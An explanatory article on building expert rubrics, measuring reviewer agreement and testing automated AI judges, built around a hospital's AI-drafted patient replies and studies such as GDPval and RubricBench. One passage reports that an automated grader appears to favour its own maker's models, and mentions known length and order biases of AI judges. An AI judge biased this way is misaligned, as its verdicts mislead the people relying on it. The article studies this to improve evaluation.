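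In this method, the experts' consensus defines the truth. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels, and that reasonable people could disagree about what counts as neutral. A hospital has the same problem with questions like whether a reply needs a backup plan, but it has the advantage of sometimes being able to find out what happened to the patient.

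### OpenAI's guides for sensitive conversations

OpenAI worked in a different order when it wrote standards for how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, to the features of these conversations and of good and bad responses. They cover self-harm and suicide, emotional reliance on AI, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. The guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from attachment that harms a person's relationships or wellbeing, or interferes with their obligations.

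The company first defined the problem and began to measure it, then reviewed its definitions with outside experts, retrained the model, and measured again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed over several months. Some wrote ideal responses, and others rated or analysed the model's responses or gave general advice. Starting from a company's draft saves experts time but may make them less likely to notice what the draft leaves out.

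One of OpenAI's examples shows why such a guide needs more than one criterion. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply takes the fear seriously and says clearly that no aircraft can do this. If the standard required only empathy, a reply that affirmed the delusion could pass.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious situations of this kind. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o, depending on the topic. OpenAI deployed the update on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The experts agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, without correction for chance.

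OpenAI also reports that, in automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, 92% of the new model's responses complied with the guide, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. These figures can't be compared with the clinicians' ratings, which used GPT-4o as the baseline. OpenAI used the guides to teach the model as well as to score it, so the 92% is good evidence that the model follows the guide but weaker evidence that the guide is right. Clinicians disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, so some would presumably object to responses that comply.

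### What a poor rubric does to good reviewers

*RubricBench* shows what can go wrong when a team short of experts has a language model write the rubric. It contains 1,147 pairs of AI answers, and people have already established which answer in each pair is better. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident.

Two experienced evaluators used a rubric to pick the better answer in 100 of these pairs. With rubrics written by people, they were right 92% of the time. With rubrics written by Google's Gemini, they were right 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Gemini itself scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. The experiment involved only two evaluators and deliberately tricky pairs, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary outputs. Still, it suggests that a bad rubric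 can cancel out most of a good reviewer's judgement.

In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it passed an answer that assumed 3% and failed one that asked. Similarly, for the nausea message, a rubric that required clear advice about diet would have passed the AI's draft and failed the physician's reply, which asked about pregnancy.

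How well a model can write a rubric seems to depend on the field. For *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,723 documents by finance professionals in 57 occupations. They compared criteria that a model wrote from a task description with criteria that a model extracted from the real documents, by checking both against standards found in other documents of the same type. In 30 conventional occupations, where the usual documents are common on the internet, the criteria written from a task description covered 89.2% of the standards and the extracted criteria covered 90.7%. In 27 specialised occupations, the figures were 78.0% and 99.1%.

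The test favours extraction, because the standards used as correct answers came from the same kind of document, and no practitioners checked the results. But models have plausibly learned more about what a typical research report contains than about documents that are rarely published.

A hospital with thousands of old replies could easily start by extracting criteria from them. It would need a different filter from the one Wang and colleagues used, which kept only features that appeared in at least 60% of the documents. That filter would drop a question about pregnancy, which belongs in far fewer replies.

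A model can still help draft a first list of criteria. In Shankar and colleagues' study, GPT-4's suggestions pleasantly surprised eight of the nine participants, and they typically deleted some and added one or two of their own. Experts should do this editing, because the serious faults in the *RubricBench* examples were omissions that only someone who understood the request would notice.

### Writing one criterion

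When criteria are vague, reviewers tend to go by general impressions. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators given several criteria for judging AI answers merged them into a few overall judgements. They favoured dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. They also gave different reasons for scores they all agreed on.

Suppose the hospital's first rubric includes the line "the tone is appropriate". Three clinicians fail drafts under it and give different written reasons. One draft ignored the patient's fear, another seemed to blame the patient for missing a dose, and the third was full of jargon. These should be three separate criteria, because a draft can fail one and pass the others.

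The team takes the first and writes, "If the patient expresses worry, the reply acknowledges it before giving instructions." It then looks for examples, such as a message from a patient who says she has been nauseous for two weeks and is scared that something is seriously wrong.

| Opening of the draft | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Two weeks of nausea is a long time, and I can see why you're worried." | Pass | It responds to what she wrote. |
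| "Take your tablet 30 minutes before breakfast." | Fail | It ignores her fear. |
| "Sorry to hear that. Take your tablet 30 minutes before breakfast." | Borderline; fail | It could open a reply to any message. |

The clinicians argue about the third draft, and some admit to writing replies like it. The senior clinician rules that it fails, and the team amends the criterion to require that the acknowledgement refer to something the patient wrote. Another hospital might reasonably pass the draft, but either way the ruling and its reason need to be in the standard so that the next reviewer doesn't have to decide again.

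Then a draft arrives that nobody foresaw. A frightened patient reports chest pain spreading down his arm, and the AI writes three kind sentences about how alarming this must be before telling him to call an ambulance. The draft passes the criterion perfectly, and it could delay a patient who may be having a heart attack. The team revises the text:

> If the patient expresses worry, the reply acknowledges it by referring to something the patient wrote. If the reply tells the patient to get emergency help, that instruction comes first.

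The team adds the chest pain draft to the examples as a fail. It must also recheck earlier drafts that advised emergency help, because some that passed may now fail. This change easily meets the first-day test, since any physician would have agreed to it if someone had raised it.

The new wording could cause problems of its own, so reviewers who didn't help write it should try it on held-out drafts. If they reach different verdicts on the same draft, the wording needs more work, even if it seems clear to the people who wrote it.

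### Pass or fail, or a scale

The tone criterion is a yes-or-no item. Zhang and colleagues use only such items, usually four to six per request, and each checks one thing. This makes verdicts easy to verify and disagreements easy to locate. They concede that the yes-or-no format loses nuance, particularly for tasks like creative writing, where quality is a matter of degree.

Scales preserve nuance, but reviewers may mean different things by a 3 out of 5. Wang and colleagues accept a scale only if it has an objective rule for each score. One of their criteria gives a financial report a point for each of four risk measures it lists, so any careful reader should arrive at the same number. They exclude criteria such as "the analysis is deep and thorough" and aim for wording that would lead two evaluators to give the same score at least 90% of the time. They don't split everything into single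 facts, because a complex task would then need more than 1,000 items. Their finished rubrics have 38 to 49 items.

A pass-or-fail grade suits anything that could harm a patient, because the hospital team has to decide whether to send the draft, and a score of 3 out of 5 doesn't settle that. A scale is more useful for qualities the team wants to improve over time, such as how much of a draft a clinician can keep.

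The standard must also specify how to combine the criteria. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study pointed out that outputs must always meet some criteria but can occasionally fail others. If the hospital only counts how many criteria a draft meets, a kind, clear and well-organised reply that never asks about pregnancy could score four out of five.

AI judges make this mistake even with good rubrics. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a judge found that both answers failed an essential requirement, then chose between them by counting the items each satisfied. In another, the judge found that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric demanded, but preferred it anyway because it explained the problem better. A hospital can avoid some of this by marking the essential criteria and stating that a draft fails if it misses any of them. Wang and colleagues similarly subtract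 points for catastrophic failures, but a draft can still make up for a serious fault if its other scores are high enough.

### Fixed rules or room for judgement

Detailed rules are easier to apply consistently, but a wrong rule can produce the same error each time. In one *RubricBench* example, a user asked for code to convert every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't realistic. The model-written rubric required a particular software library that the user had never mentioned. It led the judge to fail an honest answer that explained the difficulty and offered to handle some of the queries.

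Experts sometimes leave a criterion vague on purpose. Szymanski and colleagues found that some participants kept criteria broad to mark cases that people would need to discuss. An AI judge may apply such a criterion unreliably, but forcing the experts to write a precise rule would hide that they hadn't settled the question.

Clinicians disagree about when a reply needs a backup plan. The standard could require one when the patient's symptoms might become dangerous, give several examples, and send doubtful cases to the senior clinician. Requiring a plan every time would make scores consistent, but only by adopting one group's view, and it would add a line even to replies about appointment times. The team should keep the senior clinician's rulings on doubtful cases, because after 20 or 30 of them a more exact rule may become obvious.

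The hospital should still use a strict rule wherever an exception would almost always be a mistake. For example, the instruction to call an ambulance comes first, and reviewers don't need discretion about that. Each criterion left to a reviewer's judgement takes up a senior person's time and makes it harder to tell whether a draft passed because it was good or because the reviewer was lenient.

### When to stop revising

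A team can't tell whether its AI is improving if the standard keeps changing. If 70% of drafts passed in March and 85% passed in May, the drafts may be better or the criteria may be easier. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its guides will keep changing. Goldfarb and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the standard before they tune a judge and leaving it unchanged during tuning, so any faults they discover remain for a while.

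A reasonable compromise is to number each version of the standard and change it only between rounds of measurement. When a new version is introduced, reviewers use it to rescore a sample of old drafts. If the pass rate on those drafts rises from 70% to 80%, the increase comes from the new standard, and a similar increase on new drafts would not show that the work had improved.

Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient while the text stays the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a study in which people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, with a control idea included in both. If a person's rating of the control rose by one point, the researchers subtracted a point from that person's later ratings before looking for improvement. A hospital could put several old drafts back into each batch for the same purpose. Several would be better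 than one, because a reviewer might remember a single draft or have changed their mind about that draft alone.

The first version of the standard can be finalised when reviewers who didn't write it can apply it consistently and a fresh batch of drafts reveals no important new faults. However, Shankar and colleagues point out that any change to the model or its instructions can set off criteria drift again. Before using the old standard on a new model, the clinicians should read some of that model's drafts without the rubric and look for faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

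## What does it mean when reviewers disagree?

Suppose two clinicians who didn't write the hospital's standard use it to score the same 100 new drafts separately. They agree on 92, passing 90 and failing 2. They disagree on the other 8, and each fails 4 that the other passes.

| | Clinician B passes | Clinician B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A passes | 90 | 4 |
| Clinician A fails | 4 | 2 |

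The two clinicians agree on 92% of the drafts, almost entirely because they both passed most of them. They mostly disagree about which drafts are bad. Each failed 6, but only 2 of those were the same.

### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who passed nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement the reviewers reached with the agreement they would reach by chance:

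> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two clinicians would agree if each kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Each passes 94% of drafts, so both would pass the same draft 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and both would fail it 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 88.72%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

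Kappa is this low because failures are rare. If the clinicians had both passed 46 drafts, both failed 46 and disagreed on 8, with each passing 4 of those, they would still have agreed on 92%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives a more extreme example. If 95% of items belong to one category, chance agreement is 90.5%, so reviewers who agree on 90% of items agree less often than expected by chance.

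*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether this is a flaw in kappa. Gwet objects that the formula treats every rating as if the reviewer had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when nearly all the subjects are alike. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, assumes much less chance agreement when one category dominates, and for the 100 drafts it is about 0.91.

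Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, can mislead. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of AI models for geographic data, two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another. The review reports a kappa of 0.00 for both, because nearly all the scores were identical. When every score is the same, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Raw agreement can also mislead when chance agreement is high. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a study of commercial recommendations by AI systems from different providers, found 95.1% agreement where chance would have produced 93.0%. The study treats the resulting kappa of 0.29 as the better measure of agreement.

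For the hospital, the kappa of 0.29 is closer to the truth than 0.91, because the review exists to find bad drafts. But that figure depends on so few bad drafts that it would have been 0.42 if clinician A had also failed just one of the drafts that only clinician B failed. The team should therefore publish the table of counts next to any coefficient. It can also give the clinicians a batch with more failures, for instance by planting errors. Their kappa on that batch is better evidence of whether they recognise the same bad drafts, though it won't show how well they agree on an ordinary day's messages.

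### What Krippendorff's alpha adds

Cohen's kappa is for two reviewers who have both scored everything, and its basic form treats all disagreements as equally serious. A hospital may instead have three clinicians, one of whom missed a batch, and some criteria scored from 1 to 5.

Krippendorff's alpha can handle all of this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). For the 100 drafts, the clinicians disagreed 8% of the time and would have disagreed about 11.3% of the time by chance, so alpha is also about 0.29. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends alpha over Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for several raters, when some ratings are missing or the categories are ordered.

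When categories are ordered, the team can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In the geospatial review, the raters disagreed most about how easy the models were to access and deploy, but always by a single level. Their kappa was 0.912 when the researchers weighted disagreements by size.

### Why 0.67 is a convention

Goldfarb and colleagues wanted their experts to reach an alpha of at least 0.67. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, write that researchers who label language data often treat 0.8 as a guarantee of quality and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. They trace the 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, where he observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. That reason doesn't apply to a hospital deciding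 whether to send a message, because the hospital isn't correlating two variables.

The verbal labels for kappa are no more settled. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on the widely used Landis and Koch scale but "moderate" on the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*. The hospital's 0.29 is "fair" on the first scale and "minimal" on the second. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which uses the Landis and Koch scale, acknowledges that the scale's categories are arbitrary.

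A more serious problem is that a coefficient measures how much reviewers disagree but not in what way. Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated this with simulated data whose correct labels they knew. They corrupted the labels, trained a small neural network on them, and compared its apparent accuracy with its real accuracy. When the errors were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, and it was more accurate than it appeared. When the simulated reviewer overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its mistakes then matched mistakes in the test labels, which in some cases made its apparent accuracy higher than its real accuracy even when kappa was above 0.8.

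The two clinicians could have a similar problem. Suppose clinician A had failed all 8 disputed drafts and clinician B had passed them. Kappa would barely change, from 0.29 to 0.31, but clinician A would fail five times as many drafts as clinician B. The team could compare their failure rates to find out that one reviewer was strict and the other lenient.

A threshold for reviewer agreement is still useful as a prompt to investigate, if the team sets it before seeing the results. It should be stricter for a criterion about emergencies than for one about tone, and a team that meets it should still read the disagreements.

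### Four causes of disagreement

Two clinicians can disagree about a draft for quite different reasons, and a fix for one can be useless for another.

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear criterion | One clinician counts "call us if you're worried" as a backup plan. The other expects a list of symptoms to watch for. | They explain the criterion differently. | Rewrite the criterion, add the draft as an example, and rescore the drafts affected. |
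| Slip | A clinician overlooks a sentence telling the patient to stop a tablet. | The clinician changes the score on a second reading. | Correct the score and keep a count of slips. |
| Missing information | The draft suggests ibuprofen, and neither clinician knows whether the patient has kidney disease. | Both name the same fact as the one that would settle it. | Look up the fact, or write a rule for when nobody can. |
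| Difference of professional opinion | One clinician thinks a list of warning signs would frighten the patient for no good reason. | They still disagree when they have the same facts and read the criterion the same way. | Ask the senior clinician to rule, and keep both opinions on file. |

When two clinicians disagree, it makes sense to check first for slips, such as a missed line, because that takes only a few minutes and could avoid a needless debate about professional values. Each clinician rereads the draft without seeing the other's score. If they still disagree, each explains what they think the criterion requires and what fact would change their verdict.

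The review form can collect some of this information from the start. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a set of tests of whether chatbots treat people well, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues let reviewers answer "unsure" when a criterion had more than one reasonable reading or essential context was missing, and asked them to name the exact ambiguity. Their in-house experts chose "unsure" in 11 of 87 assessments of an automated judge's verdicts. If the form had offered only "yes" and "no", the experts would have had to guess in those 11 cases.

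Somebody who wasn't involved in a disagreement can't reliably identify its cause from the written record. In *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), two researchers read 40 proposed changes to criteria and labelled the kinds of disagreement behind them. Agreement between the two researchers, measured by alpha, was 0.48 for disagreements about meaning, 0.41 for disagreements about goals, and close to zero for differences in information, expectations and taste. An AI had written the proposals, most of them without a stated reason, so the researchers had nobody to ask, whereas the hospital can ask its clinicians why they disagree.

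### Experts' agreement in ImpactBench

Nineteen outside experts in fields such as psychology and communication reviewed simulated conversations for ImpactBench and gave 297 ratings on 18 criteria. Most conversations had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether a second expert would have agreed. For four criteria, four or five experts rated the same nine conversations as pass, borderline or fail.

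| What the chatbot should do | Agreement between pairs of experts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Help the user learn step by step | 44.4% | 0.121 |
| Encourage real-world social connection | 70.0% | 0.497 |
| Correct a false sense of intimacy | 73.3% | 0.521 |
| Suggest breaks or limits | 70.4% | 0.538 |

None of the four reaches 0.67. The exact figures are uncertain because each is based on only nine conversations. The calculation also counts the difference between a pass and a borderline as heavily as the difference between a pass and a fail. Still, the criterion about learning stands out, perhaps because some experts distinguished in their comments between supporting a learner's own reasoning and just giving step-by-step instructions. A chatbot that dictates every step of an essay could pass under one reading of the criterion and fail under the other.

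The experts' other comments point to different causes of disagreement. They asked whether "real-world" connection includes talking to other people online, which a better definition would settle. They also questioned whether a feeling of intimacy with an AI is always harmful, but that is a disagreement about what is good for people, and rewording the criterion won't resolve it. A single average for all four criteria would have hidden which criterion did worst and why.

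### What simple wording leaves out

Even a criterion that seems clear can depend on knowledge that only its author has. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues held workshops where 27 people discussed how AI images should depict six objects from their cultures. The participants were blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The researchers turned their answers into short yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet all of them to pass.

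The person who had led each rubric's creation then applied it to 50 new images, as did a colleague who had not worked with the participants. They agreed on 64% of images of a guide cane and 88% of images of a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. For each of the other four objects, they agreed on 92% to 100% of images.

One criterion for the cane was that its body "must have sections that are a white color". The colleague took this to mean at least two white sections, but the author meant that one was enough. Changing the text to "at least one section" would fix that. A harder case was the rule that a Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, must not have "heavy embellishment". The author remembered that participants liked a decorated border and objected only to decoration elsewhere. The colleague hadn't heard those conversations and allowed no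 decoration. They agreed on this criterion for only 58% of images.

Yet their final verdicts on the saree matched 94% of the time. Most of the images failed on something else, so the two could disagree about embellishment and still both reject an image. A hospital that compares only final verdicts could likewise miss a badly worded criterion until the AI improved and that criterion began to decide whether drafts passed.

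The gap between the cane and the notetaker is also less informative than it looks, because these figures are raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. The author passed 40% of the cane images but only 8% of the notetaker images, so chance agreement was probably much higher for the notetaker. If the colleague passed as many images as the author did, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.25 for the cane and 0.18 for the notetaker, so the notetaker's criteria may not have been any clearer than the cane's. The perfect score was for a Keralan racing boat, where the author failed every image.

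### Negotiating the criteria with MultEval

Chiang and colleagues built MultEval, a website where several experts can work out criteria together. An expert who dislikes a criterion can reword it in private and see how the new wording changes an automated judge's verdicts on real examples. The expert then proposes the change to the group and can attach an example that shows why it is needed. Colleagues comment and vote, and an administrator accepts or rejects the proposal. The site also suggests what kind of disagreement each proposal reflects, and it keeps old versions so that people can see why a criterion changed.

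In a 90-minute session, four university teaching experts had half an hour to agree on criteria for judging 26 answers from a chatbot that advises instructors. They spent about ten minutes of that time combining their individual lists of criteria and agreeing on shared terms, which removed duplicates and made the rest of the work quicker.

Participants found it hard to decide how specific to make the criteria. They wanted them detailed enough for the judge to apply but not so narrow that they fitted only a few situations. Some doubted that small changes of wording made any difference to the judge. Participants had few open disputes, but said they would have argued more if a criterion had conflicted with their own experience or teaching philosophy.

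The group first resisted having an administrator ("we're all equal"), then chose one when coordination became a burden. The software gave him the final say over every criterion, but he saw the role as logistical and accepted whatever proposals came in, so in effect nobody was responsible for rejecting a bad criterion.

The session involved one like-minded team and no comparison group, so it can't establish that MultEval produces better criteria than a meeting and a shared document. It suggests that a hospital should decide who settles disputes before any arise. The experts had little open conflict, but this is weak evidence that they agreed, because they wrote the criteria together in a friendly conversation and barely tested them. Having them score new outputs independently would have been a much better test.

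### One label or a spread of opinion

Once the team has corrected slips, clarified the wording and looked up missing facts, the remaining disagreements are real differences of opinion. Adjudication turns each of these into a single label. The hospital needs one because it either sends a draft or doesn't, and engineers need one as a clear target when they tune an automated judge.

Combining reviewers' verdicts into a single label discards information. If three clinicians pass one draft, and two pass another while the third fails it, both drafts are labelled "pass", though the second is riskier to send. A single label can also make a field look more settled than it is. Professionals who graded work for OpenAI's GDPval test agreed with one another only 71% of the time. ImpactBench compares its automated judge with the experts' majority verdict, but where two experts agree only 44% of the time,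 a different panel could easily have produced a different majority.

Johnson and colleagues faced this problem with their cultural objects. Workshop participants disagreed about the appropriateness of 33% of the images. The researchers simplified the rubrics by leaving out highly contested criteria, but they acknowledge that this risks repeating the dominant view within a community. For example, the rubric doesn't mention red reflective tape on canes because participants disagreed about it. Yet the researchers had learned in the workshops that a red band often signals that the cane's user is deafblind, which somebody choosing a picture for a leaflet would want to know.

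The hospital can use the senior clinician's ruling as its single label and still keep every clinician's original score and reason alongside it. It can then report a range as well as a single pass rate. In the opening example, both clinicians passed 90 drafts and at least one of them passed 98, so the pass rate is between 90% and 98%, depending on whose judgement prevails. If the release decision would be different at 90% than at 98%, the people making it need to know the range.

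Keeping a record of how reviewers' opinions vary takes more work, and it isn't very useful for many criteria, such as whether a draft went to the right patient. It is most useful where clinicians repeatedly disagree about the same kind of message, because the team can then send those messages to a person even after it has stopped checking the others.

### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Artstein and Poesio point out that good agreement doesn't make a judgement correct, because two observers can share a prejudice. If both clinicians had passed the draft that told a nauseous 32-year-old to adjust her diet, it would have counted as a success in both their 92% agreement and their kappa.

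Some ways of raising agreement make shared mistakes more likely. Clinicians who train together and discuss every dispute learn to predict one another's scores. The senior clinician's rulings make them more consistent, but if the senior clinician tends to overlook a kind of error, the others may learn to overlook it too. A rise in kappa from 0.5 to 0.8 could mean that the reviewers have become better at spotting bad drafts, or only better at matching each other.

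Adjudication won't reveal these mistakes, because it covers only the drafts on which reviewers disagreed. In the example, the senior clinician would read 8 drafts and never see the 90 that both clinicians passed, which would contain any shared misses. The senior clinician should also read a random sample of those 90, without being told the scores. Somebody from another hospital or specialty should read some too, since a person with the same training may miss the same mistakes.

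## When can an automated judge take over from the experts?

The hospital's automated judge would receive a patient's message, the AI's draft and the written standard, and return a verdict on each criterion. Teams want one because experts are slow and expensive. If the portal receives 1,000 messages a day and a clinician needs 4.5 minutes to check each draft, the checks take 75 hours of clinicians' time a day. An automated judge can check every draft and recheck the whole test set whenever the developers change an instruction, which few physicians would agree to do.

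Longer work costs more to check. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of work, which is worth $86 at median wages. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, estimates that an AI grader costs less than a thousandth as much as human graders without special expertise. Given that saving, the decision to use an AI grader depends on whether its verdicts are good enough.

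### Testing a judge on new cases

Once the team has fixed its standard, engineers tune the judge on one part of the gold set and run it on the held-out part only when they have finished tuning. Experts should label the held-out drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts, because people approve of scores they would not have given. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts first scored answers to business cases themselves and then reviewed an AI's scores. They found 96% of the AI's grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet the rank correlation between their scores and the AI's was only 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order. The experts differed from one another about as much, so the AI may have been no worse than another expert, but the approval rate did not show how much they all differed.

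The natural standard for an automated judge is whether it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other. For a fair comparison, a team that compares two clinicians with each other should compare the judge with one clinician at a time. A panel's majority verdict is usually steadier than any single member's, so a judge measured against the majority can appear to agree better than the clinicians do.

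Planted errors can test both the human reviewers and the automated judge. Wang and colleagues check that their rubrics give an expert's document a clearly different score from a degraded version. Dev and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the known biases of AI judges, so the hospital could also pad a poor reply with polite filler and see whether its score rises. Another known bias is sensitivity to order, which the team can detect by swapping two drafts and asking the judge again which is better.

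### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the held-out set contains 200 drafts, of which the experts failed 20. The judge fails 25 drafts, including 15 of the 20 that the experts failed.

| | Judge fails | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts fail | 15 | 5 |
| Experts pass | 10 | 170 |

*Precision* is the share of the judge's alarms that were right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of the bad drafts that the judge caught, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *F1* combines the two:

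> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For this judge, F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A judge that marked all 200 drafts as failing would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. Their average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18.

The judge agreed with the experts on 185 drafts, or 92.5%. That figure is misleadingly high next to 0.67, because a judge that passed every draft would have agreed on 90% without catching any bad ones.

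F1 gives precision and recall equal importance, and a hospital shouldn't. A false alarm takes a clinician a few minutes to check, while a missed danger could injure a patient. The team should therefore set a minimum recall for each dangerous kind of fault, then decide how many false alarms it can accept. It must also state whether the scores measure how well the judge recognises good drafts or bad ones. Scored on good drafts, the same judge has a precision of 97% and a recall of 94%, but it still misses a quarter of the bad ones.

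### GDPval and its automated grader

GDPval shows how much work goes into collecting trustworthy expert judgements. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and journalists. The professionals needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. Candidates had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks.

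Each expert wrote tasks based on real work from their job. A task consisted of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. Reviewers read each of the 1,320 tasks at least three times. One reviewer, from the same occupation as the expert, had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the information provided.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared AI and human work blind. They saw the request, ranked two or more unlabelled products, and explained their rankings. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

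OpenAI then built an automated grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. Each pair of verdicts scored 1 if they matched, 0.5 if only one was a tie, and 0 if they were opposite. On this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts themselves.

Much of the agreement could be luck, so the five-point gap may make the grader seem closer to an expert than it is. If both sides had picked the AI's work at random half the time, they would have agreed 50% of the time. Corrected for that, agreement beyond chance would be about 0.42 for the experts and about 0.31 for the grader, or roughly three-quarters as much. Neither figure would be high enough to justify letting one grader, human or AI, make an important decision alone.

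The grader, which OpenAI made, did worse on capable OpenAI models. Experts also agreed with each other less about strong models' work, which is harder to tell from a human's, but the grader came closer to the experts' level of agreement when it judged other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, and they don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

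### What has replaced GDPval

These results are from 2025, and both the models and the tests have since changed. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval's 220 public tasks with AI judges instead of human experts. It replaced its single judge with a panel of three in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists GDPval outside the company's main index, which gives most of its weight for knowledge work to a newer test called AA-Briefcase. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks like GDPval's are too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole jobs. AA-Briefcase partly addresses this criticism by setting its tasks within simulated business projects that last several weeks.

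AA-Briefcase uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and draws one for each check. This reduces the effect of any one company's bias on the whole test, but a single judge still decides each check. A hospital that drafts with one company's model can more simply use a judge from another company.

In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used an OpenAI model to judge work by Google's Gemini and its competitors. Their benchmark has 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts and scans. Three experts independently checked one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. On GDPval's agreement measure, the judge agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time.

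Better models probably explain part of the improvement over GDPval, but not why the human experts agreed with each other so much more. In GDPval, experts chose the better of two whole products, partly on style and layout. In MKA, they checked one product against criteria that each stated the expected value or property. A team can therefore make judging easier by asking narrower questions. Even then, the judge differed from the experts on 3.8% of verdicts, while the experts differed from each other on 0.2%, so the judge still made some mistakes that experts rarely make.

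### How far off automated graders can be

Dev and colleagues compared AI graders' scores with experts' scores on four kinds of work and reported the average difference as a fraction of the scoring scale. For example, an error of 0.13 on essays marked from 1 to 6 is about two-thirds of a point. The table shows the lowest and highest errors among five models that each received the experts' rubric in a single prompt.

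| Work | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| AI replies to harmful requests | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| School essays | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Long answers about biology | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old, and current ones would probably have smaller errors. But the same method was several times more accurate for some combinations of task and model than for others, so a hospital can't assume that another study's error rate applies to its own system.

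The simple prompt generally did better than more elaborate methods. When a model rewrote the rubric for replies to harmful requests, errors rose above 0.43 for all five models. Software that tuned the prompt on AI-written practice answers raised GPT-4o's error on essays from 0.12 to 0.33. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned prompts fitted the practice answers and failed on real ones. The hospital should therefore tune its judge on real drafts, even if it has few.

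Detailed criteria do help when they come from experts. *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health advice, compared two automated judges with six medical experts. The judge using structured, specific criteria agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, while the one using general principles reached 0.43. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), a more precise rubric brought all four models' grades closer to those of the human graders, but agreement still fell as the questions became more complex.

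Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no special expertise. It marked essays slightly more accurately than three administrative assistants, and showed no clear difference from three research assistants at marking biology. This is a reason to use AI in place of untrained graders, but a hospital can't conclude from it whether AI can replace its clinicians.

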